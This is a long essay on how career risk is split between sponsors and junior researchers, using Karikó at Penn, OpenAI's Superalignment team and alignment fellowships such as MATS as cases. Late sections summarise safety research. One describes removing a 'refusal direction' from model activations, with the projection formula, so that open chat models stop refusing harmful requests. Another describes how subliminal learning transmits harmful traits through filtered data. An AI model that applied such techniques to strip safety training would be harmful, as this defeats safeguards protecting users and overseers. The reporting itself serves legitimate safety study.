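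A later survey, *Early career training and development of academic independence*, asked 188 Japanese life scientists about their training. Those who had major responsibility for choosing the subject, forming the hypotheses and writing the papers during their doctorates were 37 percent more likely to have become associate professors than those with no such responsibility, and 8.2 percent more likely to have become full professors. Scientists who had worked on unconventional topics as doctoral students were 67 percent more likely to have published original work recently. The promotion result held after accounting for how much the scientists had published before their doctoral projects, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects abler students receiving more freedom.

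However, everyone in the survey had stayed in academia. The researchers began with 1,697 people who earned doctorates between 1995 and 2011, excluded 151 who weren't Japanese, and found 587 in academic jobs. They analyzed the 188 who replied, held faculty posts and had supervised students. Someone who was given a lot of freedom, failed at a long shot and left science would not appear in the results. The survey can show that successful scientists with more freedom went further, but not how many others that freedom harmed.

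The survey also found that people tend to supervise as they were supervised. Scientists who had taken major responsibility for choosing their own subject were 27 percent more likely to give their students the same responsibility. This is some evidence for the assumption in O'Connor's simulation that students keep their advisor's attitude to risk.

None of these studies measured long shots directly. A student with complete autonomy may choose a safe project, and a lab head may assign a very risky one. The results also may not apply to countries where students can spend five years of a doctorate on one problem. Japanese doctoral programs normally last three years, after a two-year master's degree. Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017), in *Impact of Ph.D. training*, report that half of the science and engineering students who enrolled in 2008 finished in three years and 79 percent within four.

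### When the head and the student want different things

The two-project rule reduces but doesn't remove the difference between the head's risk and the student's. In the example, the laboratory has slightly better than even odds of a successful long shot, while each student has a 7 percent chance. For most students, the benefit is a paper from the safe project. That paper may be enough to get a degree and a first job, but it won't show a hiring committee that the student can lead research.

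The lab head and the student may also disagree about when to stop. A strict two-year limit reduces a student's chance of leaving with nothing from 19 to 4 percent, so a worried student should want one. But it also reduces the laboratory's chance of getting a spectacular result from 52 to 34 percent, so a head who hopes for a single such result should not want the limit. A head who has seen earlier long shots succeed late can argue for one more year in good faith, but the student would still be taking a risk that mainly benefits the laboratory.

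By contrast, a head who needs papers for a grant renewal may want the student to drop the long shot early or never start it, even when the student would accept the risk. Shibayama found something close to this in research on autonomy. Before trusting a head's advice, a student should find out what the head needs next.

Chemistry World's *Should you choose to work on a high-risk, high-reward project* argues that individuals should often prefer the risky work. Its author, a chemist who has spent his industrial career in drug research, compares a company's favorite project with an odd one in a distant laboratory. Managers already count on the favorite to succeed, so people look for someone to blame if it fails. Nobody expects much from the odd project, so failure draws little blame and success makes everyone involved a hero. He also thinks the odds differ less than managers believe, because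 strange ideas work more often than people expect and supposedly sure things often fail.

This makes sense for someone with a permanent job at a company where everyone knows which projects were unlikely to work. A doctoral student usually has to find a new employer, who sees only that the student has no papers. A sponsor can tell that employer what the odds were, but can't pay the student the chemist's salary in the meantime.

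Still, lab heads can ease the conflict by making the student first author on the safe project, agreeing on the stopping test before anyone has put years into the long shot, and letting the student stop without losing their funding. Tlsty says that young scientists contribute to the ambitious work in her team's project on inflammation and cancer, which has an award of up to £20 million, but the team makes sure they also have something they can publish.

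### Lab heads who can't insure anyone

A lab head with ten students can afford to help the unlucky ones. In the example, about two students will leave with nothing, and a sixth year of salary for each would add about 4 percent to the 50 years of salary the lab already pays. A head with two students has a one in three chance that at least one will leave with nothing. An extra year for one of them would add 10 percent, and the grant may have ended by then.

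University Affairs' *Scientists can't take risks until they are in their 40s* describes this problem from the perspective of a lab head who had run a research group at the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute for three years. Early-career researchers ran all the laboratories on his floor, and none had money to pay themselves or their staff after their grants ended. The grants typically lasted four to five years, and the university had promised them nothing. He would lose his own job without a new grant, so he could hardly guarantee a student another year. He and his colleagues wondered why anybody would join a laboratory that might not exist in 12 months.

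He did have some risky projects, but only because he had obtained a second source of funding and two more years. Without them, he writes, he would have been "absolutely silly" to attempt the work. One reader replied that they could continue their own high-risk research only because their lab head was generous and had enough funding.

Short doctorates make this worse. The author's doctorate took five and a half years, which gave him time to fail and learn from it without endangering his degree. His students have three or four years, and each needs a safe, publishable result first. In a three-year program, the 18-month safe project from the example would leave only 18 months for the long shot. The long shot would then have a 3 percent chance of success, and even a laboratory with ten such students would have only a 26 percent chance of at least one success.

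Alon suggests that new lab heads look for a grand challenge they can divide into many good smaller projects. This could protect students well, provided the smaller projects are worth publishing even if the larger idea is wrong. Tlsty advises new heads to put some effort into safer work, because funders want to see that they can publish, and to save some time and money for riskier ideas.

She didn't do this herself. When she started her laboratory, she staked it on one large question, how cells control the copying and loss of their genes. She published nothing for several years, and the people who had hired her wondered whether they had made a mistake. The work eventually succeeded and helped her get her job in San Francisco, but she now recommends the safer course because she came close to losing her employers' confidence. A new head's student has even less time to be proved right, because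 the student's funding may end before the head's does. Unless someone else has agreed to pay, a new head can honestly offer a long shot only for the months the current grant covers, preferably after the student has finished the safe project.

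## Dependence: what happens when the sponsor leaves or loses influence

A junior researcher is dependent when their project could not continue without one particular person's support. That person's protection is revocable, because it lasts only while they are willing and able to give it. This limit applies to most sponsors, and a new lab head who can promise support only until a grant runs out is at least being honest about it. A student paid from a professor's grant has neither tenure nor a fellowship in their own name, both of which belong to the holder. A professor still has tenure when a friendly dean retires, and a researcher keeps a fellowship at least until the money is spent.

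A sponsor may take another job or retire. A sponsor can also stay but lose influence, so that colleagues refuse requests they used to grant. Some sponsors change their minds about the project, and they may be right to. The institution can also change its aims, as AT&T did after it lost its monopoly, so that managers who still believe in the work can no longer defend it.

The risk of losing a sponsor grows with the length of the project. If a sponsor has a 10 percent chance each year of leaving or losing influence, the chance that the support lasts five years is about 59 percent, and the chance that it lasts 16 years is about 19 percent. It took Katalin Karikó 16 years after joining the University of Pennsylvania to publish the discovery that later made mRNA vaccines practical.

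### Katalin Karikó's backers at Penn

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a short-lived molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, wanted to use it as a drug. Most researchers thought it was too fragile and were then much more excited about gene therapy with DNA. Elliot Barnathan, a cardiologist who was setting up a laboratory at Penn, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her idea was "completely heretical" (*A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty*, 2023). He passed over her application at first but reconsidered after she phoned his secretary.

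Barnathan hired Karikó in 1989 as a research assistant professor, a faculty post without tenure. According to Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó*, he paid her salary and tried to protect her from people who didn't understand her or her science. Together they got human cells to make large amounts of a protein that helps break down blood clots. But reviewers rejected every grant application she wrote, and she offended some colleagues. After she questioned at a meeting whether a colleague's result was more than background noise, she had to stop attending those meetings.

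In 1995 Penn took away Karikó's position because she had reached its time limit without being promoted, and she could stay only at a lower rank. Ivanova (2023), in *The scientist whose research was key to developing the COVID vaccines*, describes this as an ultimatum to give up her research or accept a demotion and a pay cut, and reports that her pay fell below her lab technician's. That same week, Karikó learned that she had cancer, while a visa problem kept her husband in Hungary.

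She couldn't easily leave, either. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that she had no green card yet, needed a job to renew her visa, and was counting on the staff discount to put her daughter through college. A junior researcher whose right to live in the country depends on the job risks losing that right as well as the project.

Barnathan stayed at Penn until 1997, according to the Academy of Achievement, so Karikó lost her position while her sponsor was still there. He could support her with money he controlled, but he couldn't extend her deadline for promotion or make the university value work that brought in no grants.

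When he did leave, for a job in industry, she lost her salary and her place in a laboratory. Her next backer was David Langer, a former trainee of hers who was now a resident in neurosurgery. He had no post to give, so he persuaded the head of his department to hire her, and her job then depended on that chairman.

Karikó reported on her work to her department chair every year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he would listen for a few minutes and then scold her for not contributing enough "dollars per net square footage" of laboratory space. In 2009, after publishing her most important results, she asked for her old rank back, and an administrator told her that she was not of faculty quality. She left for the German company BioNTech in 2013. In Nobel Prize's *Katalin Karikó* (2023), an interview recorded soon after she heard about her prize, she says that Penn kicked her out and forced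 her to retire. She later told the cardiologist Topol that she had no bad feeling toward the chairman who had put her things in the hallway.

### How Drew Weissman was different

Drew Weissman, an immunologist, joined the Penn faculty in 1997 and met Karikó at a photocopier that year. He wanted to make an HIV vaccine, and she offered to make him mRNA that carried the instructions for an HIV protein. When they tried it on immune cells in a dish, the cells made plenty of the protein but also showed strong signs of inflammation. They eventually found that replacing one of the RNA's building blocks, uridine, with a slightly different one prevented this reaction, and they published the result in 2005.

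Barnathan had also collaborated with Karikó, but he was her employer. Weissman had his own laboratory and his own reason to want the work done, and he needed a skill that she had. That made the partnership harder to break. It continued after she moved to BioNTech, when the two of them, working on opposite sides of the Atlantic, tested ways of packaging mRNA.

But Weissman couldn't secure her job. He was new, and funders and journals gave the pair little encouragement, as he told a press conference (Times Higher Education, *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*, 2023). Twelve years after they met, and four years after their main discovery, Penn refused to restore her rank. A collaborator who needs the junior researcher is likely to stay interested in the project, but the junior still needs someone who can provide a job.

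### Where the accounts disagree

Penn Medicine's announcement of the prize, *Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, Penn’s historic mRNA vaccine research team* (2023), celebrates a decades-long partnership but omits Karikó's demotion and the way she left. It discloses that Penn earns money from licensing the technology, and The Philadelphia Inquirer puts the royalties at more than $1 billion. When the newspaper asked whether Karikó should have had tenure, the university replied by praising both scientists.

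The university's alumni magazine, The Pennsylvania Gazette, reports that Karikó left after a demotion "from the tenure track". But Rockefeller University describes the post she lost as non-tenured, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Penn had turned her down for a tenure-track position. If the latter two are right, she had depended on other people's money and goodwill since she arrived, and the demotion did not take away an existing path to security.

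The sources also differ on the order of events. Baker Institute's *From Overlooked to Nobel Laureate* has Karikó losing Barnathan and then Langer before she met Weissman. Since Barnathan left and Weissman arrived in the same year, this would mean Langer hired her and left within months. Rockefeller University's account, in which she was already working in Langer's department when she began collaborating with Weissman, is more plausible.

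### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the problem in four years and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher there. The team grew to about 25 people. Not all of them were junior, but they all relied on Sutskever and Leike to get them computing power.

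The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues, December 2023), addresses the worry that people won't be able to check the work of an AI system much more capable than they are. No such system existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the future system. Collin Burns, the first author, had recently been a doctoral student at Berkeley. Sutskever and Leike were among the 12 authors.

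The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then answered new questions, making many mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those answers. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers. Suppose the small model scores 60 percent, and the large model scores 90 when trained on correct answers and 75 when trained on the small model's answers. Training on the small model's answers has then recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90.

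On language tasks, a version of GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. That rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they differed from the weak model's. A strong model can therefore do better than its teacher, apparently because the training only has to draw out abilities it already has. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to how companies actually train their models. The researchers also warned that human errors might be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors, which would make the results too optimistic.

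By the time the paper came out, the team had effectively lost its main sponsor. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that Sutskever never came back to work and no longer helped direct the team, although he remained an employee until May 2024. Kahn's sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power.

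Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work.

### Did OpenAI deliver the computing power?

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One said the shortage had prevented the team from trying its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

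It is less clear that OpenAI broke the exact terms of its promise, because the terms were so loose. One source said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it in the last year. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore defend itself by counting work done elsewhere or by pointing out that the four years don't end until July 2027, but neither argument would have helped researchers on the team when their requests for computing power were turned down.

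Kahn's sources also disagreed about the cause. Five said the problems got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, which suggests Sutskever's loss of standing mattered. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Both could be true, since Sutskever may have been getting less than he was promised even while he had influence, and his absence may have made things worse.

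### What became of the research

The research continued, mostly at a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic the month he resigned, to work on weak-to-strong generalization and related problems. Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In 2025 Leike, Burns and others published *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which went further by training models on their own answers, with no outside supervisor. On three kinds of task, this worked as well as training on correct answers.

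In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had set AI agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem. On a test with small models, the agents recovered 97 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent for its human researchers. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no significant improvement. Results on the test are therefore much better than in 2023, but the underlying problem remains unsolved.

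OpenAI still does alignment research and has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute set up for independent researchers.

### The trouble started before the sponsor left

Karikó was demoted two years before Barnathan left, and the Superalignment team lost Sutskever's help about six months before he formally resigned. A junior researcher who worries only about a sponsor leaving may therefore notice the danger too late. Refusals of the sponsor's requests are an earlier warning, especially if the sponsor used to get what they asked for.

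Karikó could carry on cheaply, like the programmers who wrote Unix on a borrowed computer, because she did the experiments herself. She was still doing them at 58. A researcher who needs thousands of specialized chips can't do that. But OpenAI's researchers had skills that competitors wanted, and the company reassigned them rather than dismissing them. They had a much better chance of continuing elsewhere than Karikó, who had a visa problem and no grants.

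These cases, like the successes at Bell Labs, are the ones people remember, so they can't show how often a project survives losing its sponsor. Karikó told an interviewer in 2020 that after the demotion she had thought of leaving and wondered whether she was good enough. If she had left in 1995, few people outside Penn would know that anything had been lost.

### More than one sponsor

Adding a second sponsor can make a junior researcher more or less secure, depending on whether the project needs both sponsors. Suppose again that each sponsor has a 10 percent chance per year of leaving or losing influence, independently of the other. A project with one sponsor then has a 59 percent chance of keeping its support for five years. With two sponsors who could each support it alone, the chance rises to 83 percent. If the project needs both, perhaps because one pays the salary and the other provides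 the laboratory, the chance falls to 35 percent.

Karikó had several backers, but mostly one at a time. A second backer in 1995 would have helped only if they had influence over promotions, which Barnathan evidently lacked. In 1997 a backer in another department saved her, which is a good argument for finding a second backer before the first leaves.

The Superalignment team had two leaders from the start. But if only Sutskever could win an argument about computing power, the team relied on one sponsor for the resource it needed most. A second advocate among the executives who set the budget would have made the team safer, provided that person's position did not depend on Sutskever's.

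### Money in the junior's name

A five-year fellowship of her own would have kept Karikó paid after Barnathan left and given the department the outside money it kept demanding. But she applied for grants again and again, and reviewers turned her down. Barnathan was valuable because he could pay for work that reviewers wouldn't fund. Giving more money directly to junior researchers helps people like Karikó only if someone other than the usual reviewers chooses who gets it.

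A sponsor could avoid this problem by giving the junior researcher control of some money in advance. For example, Barnathan might have set aside a year's salary that Karikó could take to another laboratory if he left. This would have given her time to find a new sponsor, though it wouldn't have restored her rank.

Grant money would have helped the Superalignment researchers less, because it can pay a salary anywhere but can't give an outsider access to a company's unreleased models. When OpenAI announced its gift to The Alignment Project, it similarly said that work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers. Inside the company, the nearest equivalent to a grant would have been a fixed amount of computing time that the team could use without asking anyone.

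### Putting the promise in writing

OpenAI did publish its promise, which made the shortfall embarrassing once Kahn reported it but didn't get the team any chips. A useful version would have stated how much computing time the team would get each quarter, let it carry over whatever it didn't receive, named who could reduce the amount, and said what would happen if a leader left. OpenAI could still have broken such a promise, but the researchers would have known in the first quarter, while Sutskever was still in a position to object.

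Written rules can also work against a junior. Karikó lost her post under a time limit that took no account of how long her problem might take. She needed an agreement to extend the limit for a risky project, or to judge the work on something other than grants. Barnathan couldn't have promised that alone, because the department or the medical school would have had to sign it, and they doubted her. Funded extensions in some alignment mentorship programs give juniors more time, but they don't provide a permanent post.

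Stronger guarantees of support may deter sponsors from offering any. Barnathan was just starting his laboratory and had nearly turned Karikó down. He probably would not have hired her if he had needed to guarantee ten years of pay, but he might have agreed to give her a year's notice.

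## How alignment mentorship programs divide the risk

Elliot Barnathan paid Katalin Karikó's salary, gave her laboratory space and defended her work, so she lost all three when he left Penn. Mentorship programs in AI alignment divide these jobs among several people. In MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit program based mainly in Berkeley and London, a senior researcher acts as mentor, a staff member follows the work, and donors cover the costs. The junior, whom MATS calls a fellow (formerly a scholar), does most of the research. If the mentor loses interest halfway through, the fellow should still have a stipend and a desk until the program ends.

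### How MATS works in 2026

MATS first chooses the mentors. For its winter 2024–25 program, it expected to have room for 80 fellows, but 87 researchers applied to be mentors and requested 223 fellows in total. Twelve advisers from AI companies, research nonprofits, think tanks and grantmaking organizations rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10 and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It calls this system a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects.

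Juniors apply next. For the program that starts in January 2027, MATS offered seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory and policy. Applicants to the empirical track first take tests of research taste or technical skill. Those who advance apply to particular streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. The mentors rank the applicants they want, often after an interview or a trial task. MATS then combines these rankings with the applicants' own and sends each successful applicant one offer. An unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives 2,203 applications and 126 offers, an offer rate of about 6 percent, but some of its other figures are inconsistent with each other.

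The main MATS program normally lasts 12 weeks, although MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists 10 weeks for the current one. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week and should expect to meet their mentor for at least one hour a week. Over 12 weeks, that comes to 480 hours of work by the fellow and as few as 12 hours of meetings with the mentor. Some mentors give more time, and two or three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group that works on mathematical explanations of how AI models behave. Fellows usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at the end.

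Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. Rocket, Gil and colleagues explain in a retrospective on the summer 2023 program that fellows had a reason to hide difficulties from their mentors, who would help decide whether they could continue. MATS therefore filled an earlier version of the research manager's job with coaches, who kept what they heard separate from the assessment. Today's research managers track fellows' progress and meet most mentors every week. This should help a mentor tell an unlucky fellow from an idle one, but fellows may be less frank with someone who talks to their mentor.

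After the main program, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80 percent of recent applicants have received one. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also assess the fellow's plan and final presentation in a double-blind process (MATS, 2026). So a mentor can probably block an extension but can't grant one alone.

In 2023, MATS based its decisions on extensions partly on whether a fellow had already won independent funding, and accepted 25 of 33 applicants. It now arranges the funding itself, so fellows don't have to apply for grants while they are still trying to get results. But this also means that a project can continue without convincing an outside funder that it is worthwhile.

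### Who chooses the project and who gets the credit

In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS fellows said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter chose from a list or worked on a project their mentor assigned, and the rest were in between.

The 2026 streams vary just as widely. MATS lists a stream on cybersecurity tests whose mentors set the direction and let the fellows choose the tactics. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to choose a project, as long as he agrees that it is useful and viable. In a stream on agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study when people could justifiably trust an AI system, the mentor discusses possible topics with the fellows and aims to settle on one by the second week.

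The stream run by researchers at the AI company Anthropic works more like a market. According to MATS's *Anthropic*, it begins with a session where researchers pitch projects, though fellows can pitch their own too. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. They receive their assignments in the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at key milestones.

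Fellows in the Anthropic stream often get funding to finish their projects afterward, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A junior can therefore get the most visible credit for a project that a senior thought of. This is generous, and fair if the junior did most of the work. But an employer who knows how the stream operates still cannot tell whether the junior can come up with a good project alone.

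### Who pays and who absorbs a failure

Mentors mainly contribute time. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 95 percent of mentors said taking one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. If a fellow's project fails, the mentor has lost some of that time but still has a job and other projects.

Few mentors have enough fellows to be confident that at least one will succeed at a long shot. In winter 2024–25, the typical fellow had a mentor with three fellows. MATS as a whole can spread the risk much further. If each of the 120 fellows in a cohort had a 10 percent chance of success, MATS could expect about 12 successes. Even if each had only a 1 percent chance, it would have a 70 percent chance of at least one.

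These figures assume that the projects are independent, which they often aren't. In the winter 2023–24 program, 52 percent of fellows' presentations involved interpretability, the attempt to understand the computations inside an AI model. If interpretability turned out to be of little use for safety, about half the cohort's projects would lose much of their value. MATS said it wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", and it planned to reduce interpretability's share and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. For winter 2024–25, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors.

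MATS now pays fellows $1,600 a week and covers housing, travel and weekday meals. According to MATS, the stipend rises to $7,680 a month during the extension. The money comes from donors such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the mentor doesn't have to find a grant before taking on a junior.

Paying each fellow less lets a program take more of them. The MATS stipend fell from $40 to $30 an hour after summer 2023, which MATS estimated made room for about 18 more fellows. Surveyed alumni said they would have accepted $13.50 an hour on average, and 35 percent would have taken part unpaid. But as Rocket and colleagues point out, the survey would have missed anyone who needed a higher stipend to join. The lower stipend gives MATS a larger portfolio, but makes it harder for juniors without savings to take part.

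Fellows also give up different things to take part. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done otherwise, 21 percent said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 24 percent said they would have done alignment research without a mentor. The second group probably gave up very little by joining, even if their MATS projects failed.

### What happens to the fellows afterward

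In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and either 20 or 23 mentors (its retrospective gives both numbers). It expected 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, its largest program so far. It has also begun running three programs a year instead of two. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and ARC, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

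MATS has 631 alumni, who have contributed to more than 215 publications. It reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have cofounded a start-up in the field. In 2025, MATS reported that 80 percent of pre-2025 alumni worked in the field. The later figure covers a larger group, including people who have had less time to find a job, so the drop may not mean much.

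Most alumni find work in the field, but these figures can't show how much MATS helped them, because the program selects people who already look promising and some would have joined the field anyway. They also can't show what happened to fellows whose projects failed, since a fellow who abandons a long shot and takes a job on somebody else's research agenda counts as a success.

The evidence about publications is better, though it covers only a small group. MATS reports that 75 percent of the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension published their results in some form, which could mean a forum post or a collection of code. Conferences accepted 57 percent of those results, so about 43 percent of the fellows had something accepted. At the end of the winter 2023–24 main program, before any extension, over 60 percent of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to an alignment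 career. Funding had also become a bigger obstacle for them since the start. The program had given them a mentor and possible collaborators, but a single short program rarely left time to build a record that a stranger could judge.

### A program run by a possible employer

Anthropic also runs a fellowship separate from its MATS stream. It announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, due to start in March 2025, and the program now lasts four months. The fellows are not employees. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, which the fellows choose and shape with them, and the work has to fit the company's research priorities.

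| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 12 weeks | Four months |
| Who proposes the project | Mentor, fellow or both, depending on the stream | Mentors pitch, and fellows choose and shape the project |
| Pay | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | $3,850 a week, plus benefits |
| Computing budget | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | About $15,000 a month |
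| What may follow | An extension of 6 to 12 months | An extension or a job offer |

Anthropic made full-time offers to more than 40 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts, according to a posting for its 2026 security fellowships. This avoids the limit that Gross and Bergstrom saw in academic supervision, where a supervisor may know how hard a student worked but have no job to offer. A mentor at Anthropic can watch a fellow work for four months and then recommend them to an employer with money to hire. The company doesn't promise anyone a job, but if a fellow's project fails for good reasons, the people they worked with know that and may be hiring.

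Anthropic pays its fellows, approves their projects and offers the most obvious next job. If its priorities change, a fellow could lose all of these at once, much as Karikó did. MATS fellows can look for support from several employers, and the program arranges US visas for those who need them. Anthropic's fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

According to the same posting, over 80 percent of earlier Anthropic fellows produced papers. Carl Bergstrom questioned a similar success rate at the European Research Council, but Anthropic claims much less, because a project can fail at its original aim and still yield a paper. Even so, if four in five fellows have a paper after a few months, most are probably working on problems where they can expect to find something publishable.

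SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, requires a smaller commitment. Mentors propose projects and juniors apply to work on them remotely and part-time, usually for about three months. Juniors can take part while keeping a job or finishing a degree, so if a project fails, they lose some evenings and weekends but not their income. They also have much less time for research than a full-time fellow. SPAR is therefore a low-risk way to find out whether an idea deserves more work, and one of the best-known results from MATS began there.

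### How two juniors found the refusal direction

AI companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began studying how this works inside a model as a SPAR project. Their mentor, Nina Panickssery, was not a senior researcher and had been a MATS fellow herself that summer. She had suggested looking for a single direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to refusal.

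Arditi then continued the work in the winter 2023–24 MATS program, in the stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. To select participants, Nanda accepted 30 people for a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint, and 10 of them went on to the main program.

As a model processes a request, it turns the text into lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected these numbers while models processed harmful and harmless instructions. They subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction pointing from "harmless" toward "harmful". They did this at several places in the model and kept the direction that worked best in tests.

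The researchers removed this direction to test whether the model used it. If **x** is the model's internal activity and **r** is the direction with its length set to 1, the new activity is **x** − (**r** · **x**)**r**. This subtracts only the part of **x** that lies along **r**. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction while a model was processing a harmless request, the model refused it. The method worked on 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

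The result matters for safety because anyone who can edit a model's internal numbers can remove this kind of training with few resources. Most of the models' other abilities changed little, but their scores on a test of truthful answering fell. The study doesn't fully explain what the direction represents, and the method is no use to someone who can only message a chatbot.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Panickssery, who was more experienced than Arditi, first proposed extracting a refusal direction and advised the early work. Arditi, a junior researcher, led the project and made the main discovery, that removing one direction was enough to stop refusal. Nanda was the main supervisor, and Wes Gurnee advised on methods.

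This project was only moderately risky, because the researchers could test a direction quickly and would probably have learned something about refusal whatever the result. It still took longer than one program. Arditi and Obeso described their first experiments in December 2023, and the full paper appeared in June 2024.

### How two fellows studied subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and Minh Le were Anthropic fellows when they shared first authorship of *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines whether one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

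In the simplest experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything else, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student started from the same original model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. Numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls didn't have this effect.

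The researchers then tried a more worrying trait, using a teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions because it had earlier been trained on insecure code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of a set of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that any model could decode. Two copies of one model start with the same internal settings, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it toward the teacher in other ways. The paper includes a proof that, under certain conditions, a single small enough step of such training can't move the student further from the teacher,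 whatever the training data is about, but real training takes many steps.

The fellows had experienced collaborators, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI. Evans and some of the other coauthors had shown a few months earlier that training a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in general, which gave the fellows a tested way to produce a harmful teacher model. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the paper's eight authors had the original idea, which is a problem for a junior researcher who needs to prove they can come up with original ideas.

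This project looks more like a long shot, since most people would have expected filtered lists of numbers to carry no trace of owls. It was also quick to test, so a negative answer would have taken the fellows a few weeks and left them time to try something else. Equally strange ideas that failed would be much less well known.

### Which long shots fit into 12 weeks

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Its report sorts them into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established research agenda. Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers help others get work done, for example by managing projects or explaining research to policymakers. Although the interviews are not a representative survey, they record the impressions of people who make hiring decisions.

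An iterator can test several long shots in 12 weeks. If each idea takes three weeks to test and has a 5 percent chance of working, a fellow can test four, with a 19 percent chance that at least one works. Speed helps, so the mentors of the Anthropic stream look for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly."

A connector's long shots usually don't fit the program's schedule. Someone who needs a year to find out whether a new theory makes sense will have only a plan and some partial arguments to present at the end of the main program. Their mentor can still endorse an extension, and the mentor's protection matters most at this point. But even a full year's extension gives the fellow about 15 months in total, less than the two years Steven Chu had already gone without results when his managers urged him to stop.

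Theoretical work is especially hard to fit in. An agent foundations fellow who settles on a topic in the second week has about ten weeks left, which may be enough to prove a small result but probably not to develop a new approach. At ARC, most fellows work on several projects during their stay. Having several projects makes a fellow less likely to leave with nothing, as do the safe projects that some lab heads give their students, but it also leaves less time for the hardest problem.

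Amplifiers don't usually do long-shot research, but they may start organizations, which also often fail. Mentors in winter 2023–24 thought 16 percent of the fellows they assessed could found a new AI safety research organization. MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. Twelve weeks may be enough to find a cofounder and write a proposal, but not to learn whether the organization will last.

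Employers' preferences also push fellows toward short projects. The technical organizations MATS interviewed mostly wanted iterators, although a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS thinks that producing people who can set new agendas may be worth more to the field than adding people to existing ones. But a fellow who needs a job in three months has good reason to choose the quick experiment.

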